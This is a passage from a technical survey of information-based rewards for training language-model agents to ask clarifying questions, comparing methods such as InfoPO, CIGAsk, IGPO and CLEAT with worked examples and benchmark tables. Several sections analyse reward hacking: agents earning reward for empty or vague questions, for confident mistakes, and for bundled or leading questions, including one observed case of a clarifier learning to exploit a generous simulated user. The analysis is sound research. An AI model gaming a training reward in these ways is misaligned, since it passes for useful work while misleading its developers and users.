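where the last term is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of π̄ from q. Since a divergence is never negative, the average reward is at least the mutual information and usually more. Suppose that after the placeholder the agent nearly always asks again, and cancels the lamp or the kettle with a probability of only 0.05 each. The question about the order then earns ln (1 / 0.05) = 3.00 nats, of which 0.69 are mutual information and the rest is divergence.

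An empty reply can therefore earn a reward. Suppose the agent asks something vague and every customer replies, "I just told you, I want to cancel an order." This reveals nothing about which order they mean, so the mutual information is zero. But after reading it, the agent looks up the customer's orders with probability 0.8 and asks again with probability 0.2, while after the placeholder these probabilities are 0.4 and 0.6. The average reward is

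0.8 × ln (0.8 / 0.4) + 0.2 × ln (0.2 / 0.6) = 0.33 nats,

nearly half of the 0.69 nats that the theorem gives to a reply that settles the matter.

Kong and colleagues tested whether the wording of the placeholder matters. The average divergence between the agent's behaviour with and without the real reply was 0.207 with the default placeholder, 0.193 with "Empty observation.", 0.220 with random tokens and 0.205 with a repeated filler token. None of the differences was statistically significant, so the wording seems to matter little on average. But all four placeholders withhold a real reply, so they could all add a similar divergence, and the test can't show how far any of them is from π̄.

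An earlier reward of the same kind does use an average. In *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Jaques, Lazaridou and colleagues (2018) rewarded agents in simple games for affecting what other agents did. Each agent considered several other moves it could have made, and the program averaged the other agent's response probabilities over those moves. For a clarifying question, the equivalent would be to average the agent's probabilities over replies from simulated users with different intents. Sampling more replies from the same simulated user wouldn't be enough, since that user has only one intent. Averaging across intents would remove most of the credit for empty replies, but each question would need several more replies and scoring passes.

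### How much information success requires

The second theorem sets a minimum. Suppose there are M equally likely intents and the agent identifies the right one with a probability of at least 1 − δ. Fano's inequality, a standard result in information theory, limits how often a guess can be right when the information behind it is limited. Kong and colleagues use it to conclude that the information rewards in a conversation must add up, on average, to at least

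ln M − h(δ) − δ ln (M − 1),

where h(δ) = −δ ln δ − (1 − δ) ln (1 − δ). With 16 intents and 90% success, the minimum is 2.773 − 0.325 − 0.271 = 2.18 nats, compared with 2.77 nats for certainty. (This again concerns the log-probabilities of whole actions, so it isn't a target for the averages per token that the program calculates.)

Such a minimum makes information necessary for success but not sufficient. An agent that always cancelled the order the customer wanted to keep would never succeed, yet it would have the same 0.69 nats of mutual information as one that always cancelled the right order.

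Even the claim of necessity holds only for the information, because an agent can succeed when InfoPO's reward is zero. Suppose the agent asks which of 16 meeting rooms to book, and the user names one. The agent opens the booking calendar, as it would for any room, and then books that room. Opening the calendar doesn't depend on the reply, so the question earns no reward. Booking the room does depend on it, but the reward for that step is based on comparing the conversation with and without the calendar page, and the room's name is in both versions. If nothing in the calendar affects the choice, both rewards are zero under the first theorem's definition, although the agent books the right room every time.

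The proof fails in this case because Kong and colleagues drop a term for the influence of earlier replies, which they treat as redundant. The minimum does hold if, given the agent's previous actions, each new action depends on no reply except the latest. Real conversations often break this condition. For example, a traveller may state a budget at the start that the agent doesn't use until several searches later.

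A language model often repeats what it has just been told. "A budget of $600, thanks. Which dates?" is much less likely without the user's reply, so the question about the budget gets some reward immediately. But irrelevant questions get rewarded in the same way. In the plug-adapter example, an agent that asks about the suitcase might continue with "A red suitcase, thanks. Where are you going?" This message depends on the reply, so the question is rewarded even though the suitcase's colour has no bearing on the adapter.

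### Results on three benchmarks

Kong and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-4B on the three benchmarks described earlier, with GPT-4o-mini as the simulated user. They trained on five of UserGym's eight environments and kept the other three for testing: clarifying a vague request, guessing an entity, and answering questions by search. Conversations could last up to ten rounds in ColBench and up to 50 turns in τ²-Bench, which had only 178 tasks.

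They compared InfoPO with three other reinforcement learning methods. Search-R1 comes from work on models that use search engines, RAGEN filters conversations to keep training stable, and UserRL is the strongest of Qian and colleagues' schemes for dividing task rewards among turns. The overall score in the table is the average of 13 results. The ColBench column gives the share of programs that passed all ten hidden tests, and the τ²-Bench column averages the success rates in its three domains.

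| Model and method | Overall | ColBench | τ²-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, untrained | 0.267 | 14.0% | 11.7% |
| 7B, Search-R1 | 0.397 | 35.2% | 13.5% |
| 7B, RAGEN | 0.410 | 34.8% | 16.7% |
| 7B, UserRL | 0.395 | 32.7% | 12.7% |
| 7B, InfoPO | 0.455 | 42.6% | 17.7% |
| 4B, untrained | 0.326 | 15.3% | 13.1% |
| 4B, Search-R1 | 0.405 | 35.5% | 14.7% |
| 4B, RAGEN | 0.407 | 36.1% | 15.2% |
| 4B, UserRL | 0.416 | 34.2% | 11.3% |
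| 4B, InfoPO | 0.481 | 43.9% | 16.7% |

Two methods that only change the prompt helped much less than training. ReAct has the model alternate between reasoning and acting, and Reflexion has it reflect on its mistakes. The best score from either was 0.288 with the larger model and 0.345 with the smaller one. On ColBench, both InfoPO models did slightly better than GPT-4.1 (40.3%), though GPT-4.1 had a higher overall score (0.533).

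The overall score mixes success rates with accumulated rewards. One environment, where the agent clarifies a vague request, has scores near 1.9 and accounts for about a third of the 7B model's average. But InfoPO's lead doesn't depend on that environment. With InfoPO, the 7B model beat all three trained baselines in seven of the eight UserGym environments, and the 4B model beat them in all eight. Among the environments held out for testing, the largest gain was on search questions, where the 4B model scored 0.849 and the best baseline scored 0.714.

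The gains are harder to reconcile with the idea that InfoPO helps mainly by providing a signal in groups whose final rewards are all identical. Such groups were far more common on τ²-Bench than on the other benchmarks, yet InfoPO's lead over the best baseline there was only 1.0 point for the 7B model and 1.5 points for the 4B model, compared with more than 7 points on ColBench. The main benefit may instead come from telling good turns from bad ones within conversations whose final rewards already differ. But τ²-Bench also has longer conversations and few tasks, and the information reward had a smaller weight there, so the comparison doesn't isolate the cause.

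The τ²-Bench lead is also small compared with other differences in the results. Kong and colleagues give the 7B model's airline score as 16.3% in one place and 15.0% in another, and the lower figure would reduce its average to 17.3%, only 0.6 points above RAGEN. When they replaced the simulated user with the more reliable GPT-4.1 at test time, without further training, the same model's average rose from 17.3% to 21.5%, a larger difference than the one between InfoPO and RAGEN.

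On UserGym and ColBench, the agent trained with InfoPO took more turns early in training while its messages got shorter. Under UserRL, the number of turns and the message length both fell from the start. On UserGym, the information rewards also became concentrated in the first few turns, as one would expect from an agent that asks first and then acts. On τ²-Bench, where the untrained model's conversations were already long and repetitive, InfoPO reduced the number of turns from the start of training.

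InfoPO also worked on tasks without a user. With a 1.5-billion-parameter model, its success rate kept rising on Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes, and on WebShop, a simulated shopping site, while the baselines collapsed.

### When the change is for the worse

InfoPO's formula uses the action the agent took, whether or not it was correct. Suppose the customer replies, "The one I ordered on Monday," meaning the lamp, but the agent misreads the dates and cancels the kettle. If the reply raised the probability of "kettle" from 0.48 to 0.96 and the other figures are unchanged, the question still earns 0.37 nats. If the program had scored the correct action instead, and the probability of "lamp" had fallen from 0.48 to 0.04, that word alone would have contributed −2.48 nats.

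Crediting the question is reasonable here, because the agent asked the right thing and made its mistake later. But a confusing question that draws a misleading reply can earn just as much. For any given reply, the undivided reward, averaged over the actions the agent might take, is a Kullback–Leibler divergence, so it can't be negative. A single conversation can still earn a negative reward if the agent chooses an action that the reply made less likely, but the average reward is positive whenever the reply changes the agent's behaviour, even if the reply is false.

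*Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) similarly describes the social influence reward as one that agents earn for affecting other agents, whether or not anyone benefits. Jaques and colleagues acknowledge that influence can be uncooperative but argue that messages are safer than other actions. In their experiment with messages, the listening agent chose its moves with a policy trained only on the reward from the game, so it had reason to respond only to messages that helped it. InfoPO lacks this separation because one model asks the questions and acts on the replies, and the information reward trains all of its actions.

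Kong and colleagues examined whether the reward favours useful behaviour in practice. They labelled the actions in τ²-Bench conversations after the fact and didn't use the labels in training. A "good" action was a working function call that the agent hadn't misused or repeated, or a message with new content. "Meaningless" actions included invalid or repeated calls, empty messages and ending the conversation too early. A third label covered failed look-ups that still revealed something, for example that an order wasn't in the database.

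| Average information reward | Good | Meaningless |
|---|---|---|
| By the quality of the next action | 0.275 | 0.098 |
| The same, function calls only | 0.553 | 0.110 |
| By the quality of the action that earns the reward | 0.380 | 0.017 |

Good actions thus depended on the preceding reply nearly three times as much as meaningless ones, and function calls five times as much. The last row is the most relevant to training because it compares the rewards for the two kinds of action. The gap is far too large to be chance, which is evidence against the worry that the reward mostly measures random shifts in the model's probabilities.

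But the labels don't separate right actions from wrong ones. Cancelling the kettle would count as good because it is a working call that the agent hasn't repeated. Part of the gap may also follow from the definitions. An agent stuck in a loop will probably repeat itself with or without the latest reply, which gives the repeated action a low reward. A more demanding test would check whether, among the actions labelled good, those that advanced the customer's task earned higher rewards than those that didn't.

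## Whose belief is scored, and how self-scoring fails

InfoPO computes a question's reward from the agent's own probabilities, without using a correct answer. Whose probabilities to use and whether to use a correct answer are separate choices. The probabilities can come from the policy (the model in training), a lagged copy of it or a frozen model. With any of the three, the reward can depend on the probability of the true goal or answer, or only on how much the belief changed.

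Existing methods differ in which model does the scoring and whether it scores the truth. Andukuri et al. score a known good response with the original Mistral model, which training never changes. Deng et al. and Auzina et al. also score the truth, but with the policy's probabilities. Kong et al. use the policy's probabilities and leave out the truth. Without the truth, a confident mistake can receive as much reward as a correct conclusion. When the policy does the scoring, every training update changes how questions are scored as well as which questions the policy asks.

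### A confident mistake

Suppose an assistant gives each of four intents a probability of 0.25. After a reply, it gives one of them 0.97 and the other three 0.01 each. The entropy falls from 2 bits to 0.24.

| Measure, in bits | Favoured intent is right | Favoured intent is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy reduction | 1.76 | 1.76 |
| Change in the action taken | 1.96 | 1.96 |
| Likelihood gain | 1.96 | −4.64 |

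The second row shows InfoPO's measure before dividing by length. It assumes the agent acts on the favoured intent, which it would have done with probability 0.25 without the reply. Only the likelihood gain differs between the two cases. If the reply gave no reason to favour that intent, the change is a belief collapse, and the first two measures reward it.

The theory of proper scoring rules explains the difference. A scoring rule gives a forecaster a score S(q, g) for having assigned the probabilities q when the outcome was g. If outcomes really follow the distribution p, the rule is proper when no forecast has a higher average score than q = p. It is strictly proper when every other forecast scores lower. The logarithmic score, log q(g), is strictly proper because its average is

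Σ_g p(g) log q(g) = −H(p) − KL(p ‖ q),

and the divergence is zero only if q equals p.

The likelihood gain is the logarithmic score after the reply minus the score before it. Suppose the reply tells the assistant nothing, and users mean each of the four intents equally often. If the assistant raises its belief in one intent from 0.25 to 0.97, it gains 1.96 bits a quarter of the time and loses 4.64 bits otherwise, for an average loss of 2.99 bits, compared with a score of 0 if it leaves its belief unchanged.

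Negative entropy, Σ q(g) log q(g), is the logarithmic score averaged over the forecaster's own belief instead of the true frequencies. It isn't a score in this sense, because it doesn't depend on the outcome. Any belief that puts all its probability on one intent, right or wrong, gets the maximum. A reward for lower entropy therefore measures information only while the belief is calibrated, and nothing in the reward keeps it calibrated.

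Limits on the size of the reward can undo some of the protection. Li and colleagues limit the likelihood gain to between −0.5 and 2 nats, and Auzina and colleagues replace every negative gain with zero. The table gives the average gain, in nats, from an uninformative reply that moves the belief in a randomly chosen intent to 0.97.

| Equally likely intents | No limits | −0.5 to 2 nats | Nothing below zero |
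|---|---|---|---|
| Two | −1.08 | 0.08 | 0.33 |
| Four | −2.08 | −0.04 | 0.34 |

Removing negative gains makes random overconfidence raise the average reward, while under the milder limits it has roughly no effect on average. Auzina and colleagues restricted negative gains because large negative rewards otherwise dominated the reward for finding the word and made training unstable. Their outcome reward still favours the right word, so this flaw may not be serious, but the information-gain reward is no longer a proper score.

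A proper score also determines only which forecast scores best on average, and training may not reach that forecast. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) describes training a 3-billion-parameter model to state its confidence along with its answer. One of the rewards used the Brier score, a proper rule based on the squared difference between the stated confidence and the result (1 if right, 0 if wrong). In an anomalous run, the average confidence stayed near 0.1 for hundreds of steps while accuracy improved. The model had probably read a scale from 0 to 100 as one from 0 to 10, so it wrote "10" when it was fully confident. Training reinforced this misreading because, for a model that is right 30% of the time, a stated confidence of 10% has an average squared error of 0.25, compared with 0.70 for a confidence of 100%.

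### When nobody can supply the right answer

Records of real conversations rarely contain the user's full intent, and many requests have no reference answer. In those cases, a program can only reward a belief that it can't check. Research on reasoning problems suggests what happens when training continues on such a reward.

*How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) compares two families of rewards that can be computed without knowing the correct answers. Certainty rewards favour text to which the model itself gives a high probability, for example by averaging the log-probabilities of its tokens. Agreement rewards sample many answers and give 1 point to each that matches the most common one. The paper shows that both families sharpen the model's initial distribution, meaning they raise the probability of whatever the model already favoured. This helps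 if the answers it favoured are usually right. In the paper's experiments, performance rose and then fell with every method, and when it collapsed depended more on the starting model than on engineering choices.

Sharpening is a particular problem for a model that should ask questions. Suppose seven in ten sampled answers to the carryforward question use the latest year. An agreement reward pushes that share towards ten in ten. If 70% of users mean the latest year, the model's accuracy without asking may rise, but it loses the spread of answers that showed a question was needed for the other 30%.

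*When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?* (2026) measures the collapse. The table compares several certainty rewards with GRPO and gives lengths at steps 10 and 100 of training.

| | Early in training | Later, certainty rewards | Later, GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of response, tokens | about 7,300 | 731–1,049 | about 5,300 |
| Entropy | 1.05 | 0.10–0.21 | 0.92 |
| Density of reasoning words | 12.5 | 4.2–5.3 | 11.4 |
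| Repetition ratio | 0.001 | 0.017–0.030 | 0.002 |

Short responses get higher certainty scores no matter how hard the problem is, so the models stopped reasoning at length. The rewards gave a useful signal early on but couldn't sustain training.

According to the survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), minimising entropy is informative under two conditions. The starting model must already give good solutions a useful amount of probability, and its confidence must correlate with correctness on the given tasks. The second condition may not hold for an ambiguous request, because the text lacks the detail that would determine which reading is right.

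These studies rewarded answers, and a clarifying question differs from an answer in two ways. The user's reply brings in new evidence, and the reward is for a fall in entropy, so a model that is certain from the start gets no reward. The reward favors uncertainty before the reply and certainty after it, and a policy that writes out its reasoning could produce both. It could list many possible readings before the question, then begin the next turn with "So the user clearly wants…", whatever the reply was. Both texts would shift the probabilities that follow. This is an inference from the formula, and neither study observed it.

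Some protection remains without a reference answer:

- A frozen scorer can't become more certain through training. The policy can still learn which questions and phrases make that scorer falsely certain.
- With a calibrated starting belief and correct updates, yes/no replies reduce entropy by at most 1 bit on average. If the average over many conversations is higher, the starting beliefs or the updates must be wrong. A lower average proves nothing.
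- The reply is observable even when the intent isn't. A program can give a proper score to the probabilities that the model assigned to the possible replies beforehand. This detects wrong expectations about users, but not a misreading of what they said.
- The environment may provide an outcome that doesn't depend on the model's confidence, such as whether a program runs.

The last is probably the most important. He and colleagues got sustained improvement from self-verification on tasks where checking a solution is easier than producing one. They also found that training on small, specialised datasets avoided collapse, even when all the model's initial preferences were wrong. This approach is better suited to brief training on a particular set of problems than to training a general assistant.

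### A frozen scorer with the true answer

Li and colleagues' method, CIGAsk, scores the correct answer with the frozen reference model that GRPO already uses to penalize drift. After each question, it computes the log-probability of the correct answer with and without the user's reply in the conversation. The gain is the difference between the two. Both versions include the question, so the gain comes from the reply. If the reply to "Which period are you asking about?" raises the probability of 73,260 from 0.5 to 0.95, the gain is 0.64 nats. CIGAsk multiplies this by 0.3, for a reward of 0.19.

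The outcome reward is the word-overlap score of the final answer. Li and colleagues add a bonus for the decision to ask, since a conversation without a question produces no information reward. The bonus requires a label marking the request as ambiguous or unambiguous.

| Request | Model asks | Model doesn't ask |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous | +0.3 | −0.3 |
| Clear | −0.3 | 0 |

The outcome reward and the bonus add up to one total per conversation, as in ordinary GRPO. The program normalises the information rewards separately and applies them only to the questions that earned them.

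The main dataset was PACIFIC, the source of the carryforward example. It has 15,087 training examples and 1,952 test examples, and about 16% of its requests are ambiguous. Li and colleagues first trained 3- and 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 models to imitate about 1,300 curated conversations. They then ran up to 300 steps of GRPO, with five attempts per request and at most three questions per attempt. Training the larger model took about 22 hours on eight H100 processors. They also used the same method on two models from other families.

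| Model | Answer score | Asks when ambiguous | Asks when clear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 7B, prompt leaves the choice open | 0.481 | 33% | 41% |
| Qwen 7B, after imitation | 0.581 | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen 3B, CIGAsk | 0.673 | 54% | 18% |
| Qwen 7B, CIGAsk | 0.795 | 87% | 26% |
| Zephyr 7B, CIGAsk | 0.709 | 71% | 4% |
| Gemma 9B, CIGAsk | 0.774 | 81% | 3% |

Imitation improved the model's answers, but the model still never asked questions, so all of its questions result from reinforcement learning. Earlier clarification methods had reported scores of 0.681 with Zephyr and 0.726 with Gemma, although the Gemma score comes from a test set in which half the requests were ambiguous.

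The 26% leads to many needless questions because clear requests are much more common than ambiguous ones. If the test set has the same share of ambiguous requests as the whole dataset, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model asks a needed question on 14% of all requests and a needless one on 22%. About three in five of the conversations in which it asks a question would then not need one. On the same assumption, the share for Gemma is about one in six, though its answer score is slightly lower.

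Li and colleagues retrained the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on two other datasets without adjusting the settings for either. On Abg-CoQA, which has conversational questions about passages, the answer score rose from 0.638 after imitation to 0.724. On AmbigNQ, where 79% of the questions are ambiguous, the share of exactly correct answers rose from 10.9% to 51.1%. The PACIFIC model also kept its general knowledge, scoring slightly above the original model on two sets of trivia questions it hadn't trained on when made to answer directly. When it was allowed to ask clarifying questions, it did so on 5.6% of one set and 9.4% of the other.

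Freezing the scorer doesn't protect against false replies. When Li and colleagues replaced GPT-4o with the 3-billion-parameter simulator that often contradicted the hidden intent, the answer score fell from 0.795 to 0.677. With the reliable 7-billion-parameter simulator, it was 0.783.

### When the policy scores the truth itself

Scoring the probability of the correct answer removes the reward for a confident mistake, but the reward can still drift during training if the policy supplies the probabilities. Suppose the policy has memorised 73,260 as the answer for the carryforward table, raising its probability for that answer before any question from 0.5 to 0.9. Asking about the period now earns 0.05 nats instead of 0.64, though the question is just as necessary for tables the policy has never seen. Normalising within the group cancels a uniform fall in the rewards, but any noise in them then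 has a larger effect.

If the policy has already settled on one reading of the request, the reply may hardly raise the probability it assigns to the right answer, and a good question would get almost no reward. The policy then asks less and gets less practice in using replies, which could reduce the gains further.

Li and colleagues tested the effect by replacing the frozen scorer with the current policy and keeping all other settings the same.

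| Scorer | Answer score | Score when it asked | Asks when ambiguous | Asks when clear | Mean training reward, steps 1–100 and 200–300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen | 0.795 | 0.768 | 87% | 26% | 0.62, 0.78 |
| Current policy | 0.607 | 0.359 | 23% | 10% | 0.47, 0.53 |

The model did worse with the self-scored reward than with no information reward, where it scored 0.744. The self-scored model's low score after asking is consistent with a policy that stops learning from replies.

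All of these figures come from single runs with the same random seed. Changing the bonus from 0.3 to 0.1 or 0.5 lowered the answer score to about 0.70, so the results seem sensitive to small changes. The gap between the scorers is twice as large as that drop, but one unlucky run could account for part of it. It is also unclear why the self-scored run's average reward was already much lower over the first hundred steps, since the policy and the frozen scorer should be the same model at the first step. Either drift lowered the reward early, despite a low learning rate and a penalty for leaving the reference model, or something else went wrong in that run. (If the average includes the information reward, the two figures also measure slightly different things.) Repeating both runs with several seeds would help, as would scoring the self-scored run's questions with the frozen model to find out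 when the two sets of scores began to diverge.

*CIGPO* (Dou, 2026) also uses a frozen scorer, because it gives a stable, reproducible reward and GRPO keeps a reference model anyway. A 3-billion-parameter model answered questions from the HotpotQA dataset by reading documents from a fixed collection. With an outcome reward alone, the answer score reached 0.430 after 50 steps, but the model's output then degenerated into garbled text, and the score was zero from step 150. Every attempt received the same −2 penalty for bad formatting, so training could not recover. With a reward for each document's likelihood gain, the score rose to 0.518 by step 200.

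This supports using information rewards more than it supports using a frozen scorer, because Dou didn't test the current policy as the scorer. Dou also used only two attempts per group, which makes equal rewards especially common, and ran each configuration once. The gain averaged 4.06 nats in conversations with correct answers and 2.10 in those with wrong ones. But it averaged 2.97 in badly formatted conversations, so the reward also credited attempts that produced no usable answer.

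### The case for the policy's own belief

Several groups have used the policy being trained as the scorer and report large gains. *Information Gain-based Policy Optimization* (IGPO; Wang, Dai and colleagues, 2025) trains models that answer factual questions using a search engine. After each search, the program appends a fixed sentence saying there is now enough information, followed by the correct answer. The reward for the search is the increase in the answer's per-token likelihood since the previous turn, under the current policy. Each turn's credit also includes the rewards of all later turns, so a search can earn credit even if it only makes a later one possible.

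IGPO treats the reward as a fixed number during each update, a technique called stop-gradient. The update can therefore only make the rewarded searches more likely; it can't raise the reward directly by changing the scorer's probabilities. But the updated policy scores the next batch, so the scorer can still drift.

The table gives average word-overlap scores, out of 100, on seven question-answering datasets.

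| Reward | 3B model | 7B model |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome only | 32.3 | 51.9 |
| Information only | 34.6 | 53.5 |
| Both | 48.9 | 60.2 |

Wang and colleagues argue that the second row shows the reward isn't open to hacking, since a flawed reward would usually make training collapse without an outcome reward to correct it. The result suggests that scoring against the true answer helps greatly to keep training stable. InfoPO, which doesn't use the true answer, lost about a third of its score when trained on its information reward alone. But the test used a search engine, which has no hidden intent to reveal, so it doesn't cover the ways a policy might exploit a user simulator.

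Other work on search keeps the same scorer. *A²TGPO* (2026) uses IGPO's measure, again with stop-gradient. *Information Gain-based Rollout Policy Optimization* (2026) uses the policy's likelihood of the correct answer to choose which unfinished searches get more attempts. IGPO's results are the hardest to reconcile with Li and colleagues' ablation, because both come from training a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model to gather information and answer. Drift evidently doesn't ruin every training run. IGPO compares 16 attempts per question instead of five, which makes each comparison less noisy, but nobody has tested whether this explains the difference.

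One reason to score questions with the policy's own belief, according to Auzina and colleagues, is that a question that is useful to one agent may give another no new information. Their success in Twenty Questions is evidence that self-scoring can work. But after training, their smaller model's belief in the secret word grew no faster during a game than it had before, so the model's improvement may come more from giving each question separate credit than from the accuracy of its belief.

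They also tried a lagged copy of the policy, a running average of its recent weights, as the reference for the reward. Training went noticeably worse than with their usual reward. But the lagged version kept negative gains, which the usual reward removes, and the current policy's reward also did badly when it included them. The comparison therefore doesn't show that lagging is harmful.

Deng and colleagues argue that the reward should reflect the policy's own belief because the policy learns to reduce its own uncertainty. As support, they plot the log-probability of the goal before the question and after the reply over the course of training. The first fluctuated mildly, while the second stayed well above it, and the gap tended to widen. The average reward rose from near zero to about 0.15 by step 200. They conclude that the policy learned to obtain more evidence rather than to start out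 more confident.

The curves are evidence against one kind of collapse, in which the policy becomes certain before asking. But the gap could also widen because the scorer got better at extracting the goal from the same replies. Scoring early and late conversations with the starting model would distinguish the two explanations without requiring new conversations.

The argument for scoring the policy's own belief fits their system less well than it fits IGPO and CIGAsk, where the policy acts on what it learns. In their system, the result depends on the uncertainty of the fixed agent that serves the customer, so that agent would be a natural choice of frozen scorer.

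### What a frozen scorer misses

A frozen scorer measures what a reply would have told the model at the start of training. As the policy improves, this measure can become too high or too low. The probabilities in the table are invented.

| Situation | Policy, before and after the reply | Gain, nats | Frozen scorer, before and after | Gain, nats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy can now infer the year from the table | 0.90, 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.50, 0.95 | 0.64 |
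| Policy can now use a technical reply | 0.30, 0.90 | 1.10 | 0.30, 0.35 | 0.15 |

In the first row, the frozen scorer keeps rewarding a question that no longer helps the policy. In the second, it gives little credit for a question that has become valuable. Dou makes the related point that the signal can be no better than the reference model's ability to assign sensible probabilities to the answer. This probably did little harm in CIGAsk, since 300 cautious steps don't move a policy far from its starting point. It would matter more in a long training run that teaches new skills.

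Developers could replace the frozen scorer with a newer copy from time to time. The reward would then be stable between replacements but change suddenly at each one. Developers could also use a stronger separate model as the scorer, and Deng and colleagues say that any sufficiently capable model could estimate the probabilities. But a strong scorer may be able to use replies that the policy can't, which would reward questions too advanced for the policy.

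*CLEAT* (2026) measures a question's value to the current policy using outcomes instead of probabilities. It compares two attempts from the same point in a task, one with the user's answer to the question and one without it, though in the second the policy may still ask something on its own. The question's value is the difference in outcome, because an agent that succeeds after asking might have succeeded anyway. In one of the paper's examples, two policies learn the same fact, and the correct prediction depends on it. The first uses the fact and raises its expected reward from 1/2 to 1, while the second ignores it and stays at 1/2. A frozen scorer would assign the question the same value in both cases.

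CLEAT updates these values as the policy changes, so they don't go out of date, and it gives no reward for confidence alone. Its disadvantage is that each measurement takes more compute, because a paired comparison requires two continuations of the task, whereas a likelihood gain requires two passes through a model. If each continuation is scored only as a success or failure, it takes many pairs to tell a slightly useful question from a useless one.

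## Vague, leading and answer-bearing questions

Even with a good scorer, an information reward can favour a bad question, because it measures how the exchange changes the scorer's probabilities and doesn't directly measure the quality of the question's wording. The table lists four kinds of bad question and the evidence that training produces them.

| Kind of question | Example | Evidence from training |
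|---|---|---|
| Generic | "Is there any additional information you would like to provide?" | Deng and colleagues observed it |
| Bundled | "Which year, which segment and which currency?" | Predicted only |
| Leading | "You mean 2019, right?" | Predicted only |
| Answer-bearing | "Should I deliver it to your office on Friday?" | Predicted, though Li and colleagues saw models answer their own questions |

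A leading question influences the user, while an answer-bearing question influences the scorer. "You mean 2019, right?" can do both.

### Generic questions and generous users

In preliminary experiments, Deng and colleagues trained their clarifier with τ-Bench's standard simulated customer. This customer is prompted to reveal information gradually, and it took any generic question as a cue to reveal the next part of the goal. The clarifier soon learned to keep asking vague questions. This earned high information rewards in training, but the conversations became repetitive, and the habit failed in harder cases that called for precise questions. Deng and colleagues give no figures for this failure.

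The measure was correct here, because the replies did contain new information. Suppose a customer is exchanging a pair of shoes and each missing detail has four equally likely values, so learning one provides 2 bits of information. Suppose also that the assistant doesn't know which details are missing, and that one in four of its specific questions is about something the customer has no preference on.

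| Average information gain, bits | Generous simulator | Strict simulator |
|---|---|---|
| "Anything else I should know?" | 2.0 | 0 |
| A specific question | 1.5 | 1.5 |

The generic question does better with the generous simulator because it always elicits a new detail. Rewards that count candidates or score the true goal would also favour it, as would InfoPO's reward if the agent's next action used that detail. The problem therefore has to be fixed in the simulator.

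Deng and colleagues' strict simulator reveals details only in reply to a specific and relevant question. It responds to a generic one with "No, that's all" or "Just do what I asked", or asks the assistant to be more specific. If the clarifier sends placeholder text instead of a question, the simulator replies "Who are you talking to?" This rule is presumably there because the clarifier sometimes did this. Li, Zhang and colleagues trained Prour with a strict simulator for the same reason. Their verifier for the company's records reports insufficient evidence when it has no grounded answer.

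The reply "No, that's all" is untrue when details are missing. The false reply does little harm in Deng and colleagues' training, where the conversation stops after the reply and the program scores the question. If the conversation continued, the model could learn to ignore a reply that real customers usually mean.

The strict simulator is also a language model, and its output determines which questions count as vague. Training could therefore converge on the least specific question that the simulator accepts, such as "What should I know about the item and the payment?"

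Deng and colleagues tested their strictly trained clarifier with the standard, generous simulated customer. They give no test result for a clarifier trained with that customer, so it is hard to say how much the strictness improved the final results. Testing both clarifiers with both simulated customers would separate the effect of strict training from the effect of the reward.

### Which questions InfoPO rewards most

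Kong and colleagues looked for the same failure in InfoPO. After training, they labelled questions as targeted if they asked for at least one item from a predefined list of useful facts, such as an order number or e-mail address, and labelled broad openers such as "Could you tell me more?" as generic. Then they examined the 10% of turns with the highest information rewards.

They did this with and without the method's gate, which reduces the weight of the information reward when the final results in a group differ.

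| | Full InfoPO | Without the gate |
|---|---|---|
| Targeted questions among the highest-reward turns | 58.8% | 32.3% |
| Generic questions among the highest-reward turns | 12.4% | 31.2% |
| Average reward, targeted | 0.359 | 0.241 |
| Average reward, generic | 0.203 | 0.272 |
| Targeted minus generic, responses of similar length | 0.319 | −0.055 |
| Correlation between response length and reward | 0.157 | 0.352 |
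| Turns per conversation | 10.4 | 13.5 |

The full method clearly gave more reward to targeted questions. Longer responses don't explain this, since the difference was larger when Kong and colleagues compared only questions whose responses were similar in length.

But the gate changes only the weight of the information reward, not its formula. In the version without the gate, the same formula gave slightly more reward to generic questions, so it has no built-in preference for targeted ones. The formula uses the policy's probabilities, and the two versions trained different policies. With the gate, the final results had more influence on how the agent used replies, which probably made replies to targeted questions affect its next action more. The 58.8% is therefore a result of the whole training method, not of the information measure alone.

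The labels are also broad. A question that asks for six facts at once counts as targeted, and so does "Your order number is 4417, right?" Kong and colleagues give "How can I help you today?" as an example of a generic question, but it is sensible at the start of a conversation, and the reply may contain the whole request. Some of the reward for generic questions was therefore probably justified. They also don't report how common each kind of question was among all turns, so the average rewards are better evidence than the shares.

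### Several questions in one

Suppose three details of an exchange are missing (size, colour and payment method), each with two equally likely values. A question that asks for all three and gets three answers reduces the entropy by 3 bits, has a likelihood gain of 3 bits, and rules out seven of the eight combinations. Asking only about the size yields 1 bit and rules out four combinations.

Asking three questions separately would yield the same 3 bits in total as bundling them into one. If training scores each question separately, the bundle gets three times the reward of a single question. If it scores the whole conversation, both approaches earn the same reward, and any penalty for each question would give the bundle the higher score.

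These rewards are accurate, and bundling is sometimes the right choice. In the plug-adapter example, asking about the plug and the destination together earns the full 1 bit on the answer, whereas scoring the questions separately gives the first one no reward. A short form can also be easier for a user than three rounds of conversation.

The assistant can add useless questions without penalty. If it adds "And what colour is your suitcase?", a reward based on the goal's text rises by another bit when that text mentions the colour. A reward based on the answer doesn't rise, but the words of the suitcase question still get the same positive advantage as the rest of the message. Real users may also answer only part of a long question, which a simulator that answers every part doesn't reproduce.

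Deng and colleagues and Li and colleagues both discourage bundled questions by telling the model to ask one question at a time. Li and colleagues also instruct their simulator to reveal only one detail per reply, so a bundled question can't elicit more than one.

Bundling several questions into one can still improve the chance of finding a missing detail. Suppose one detail is missing and the model considers three possibilities equally likely. Asking about one of them finds the missing detail a third of the time. Asking about all three always finds it, provided the simulator answers the part that applies, a case its rules don't cover. Huang and colleagues' reward for drawing out at least one hidden sentence has a similar weakness, since only one part of a bundled question has to succeed.

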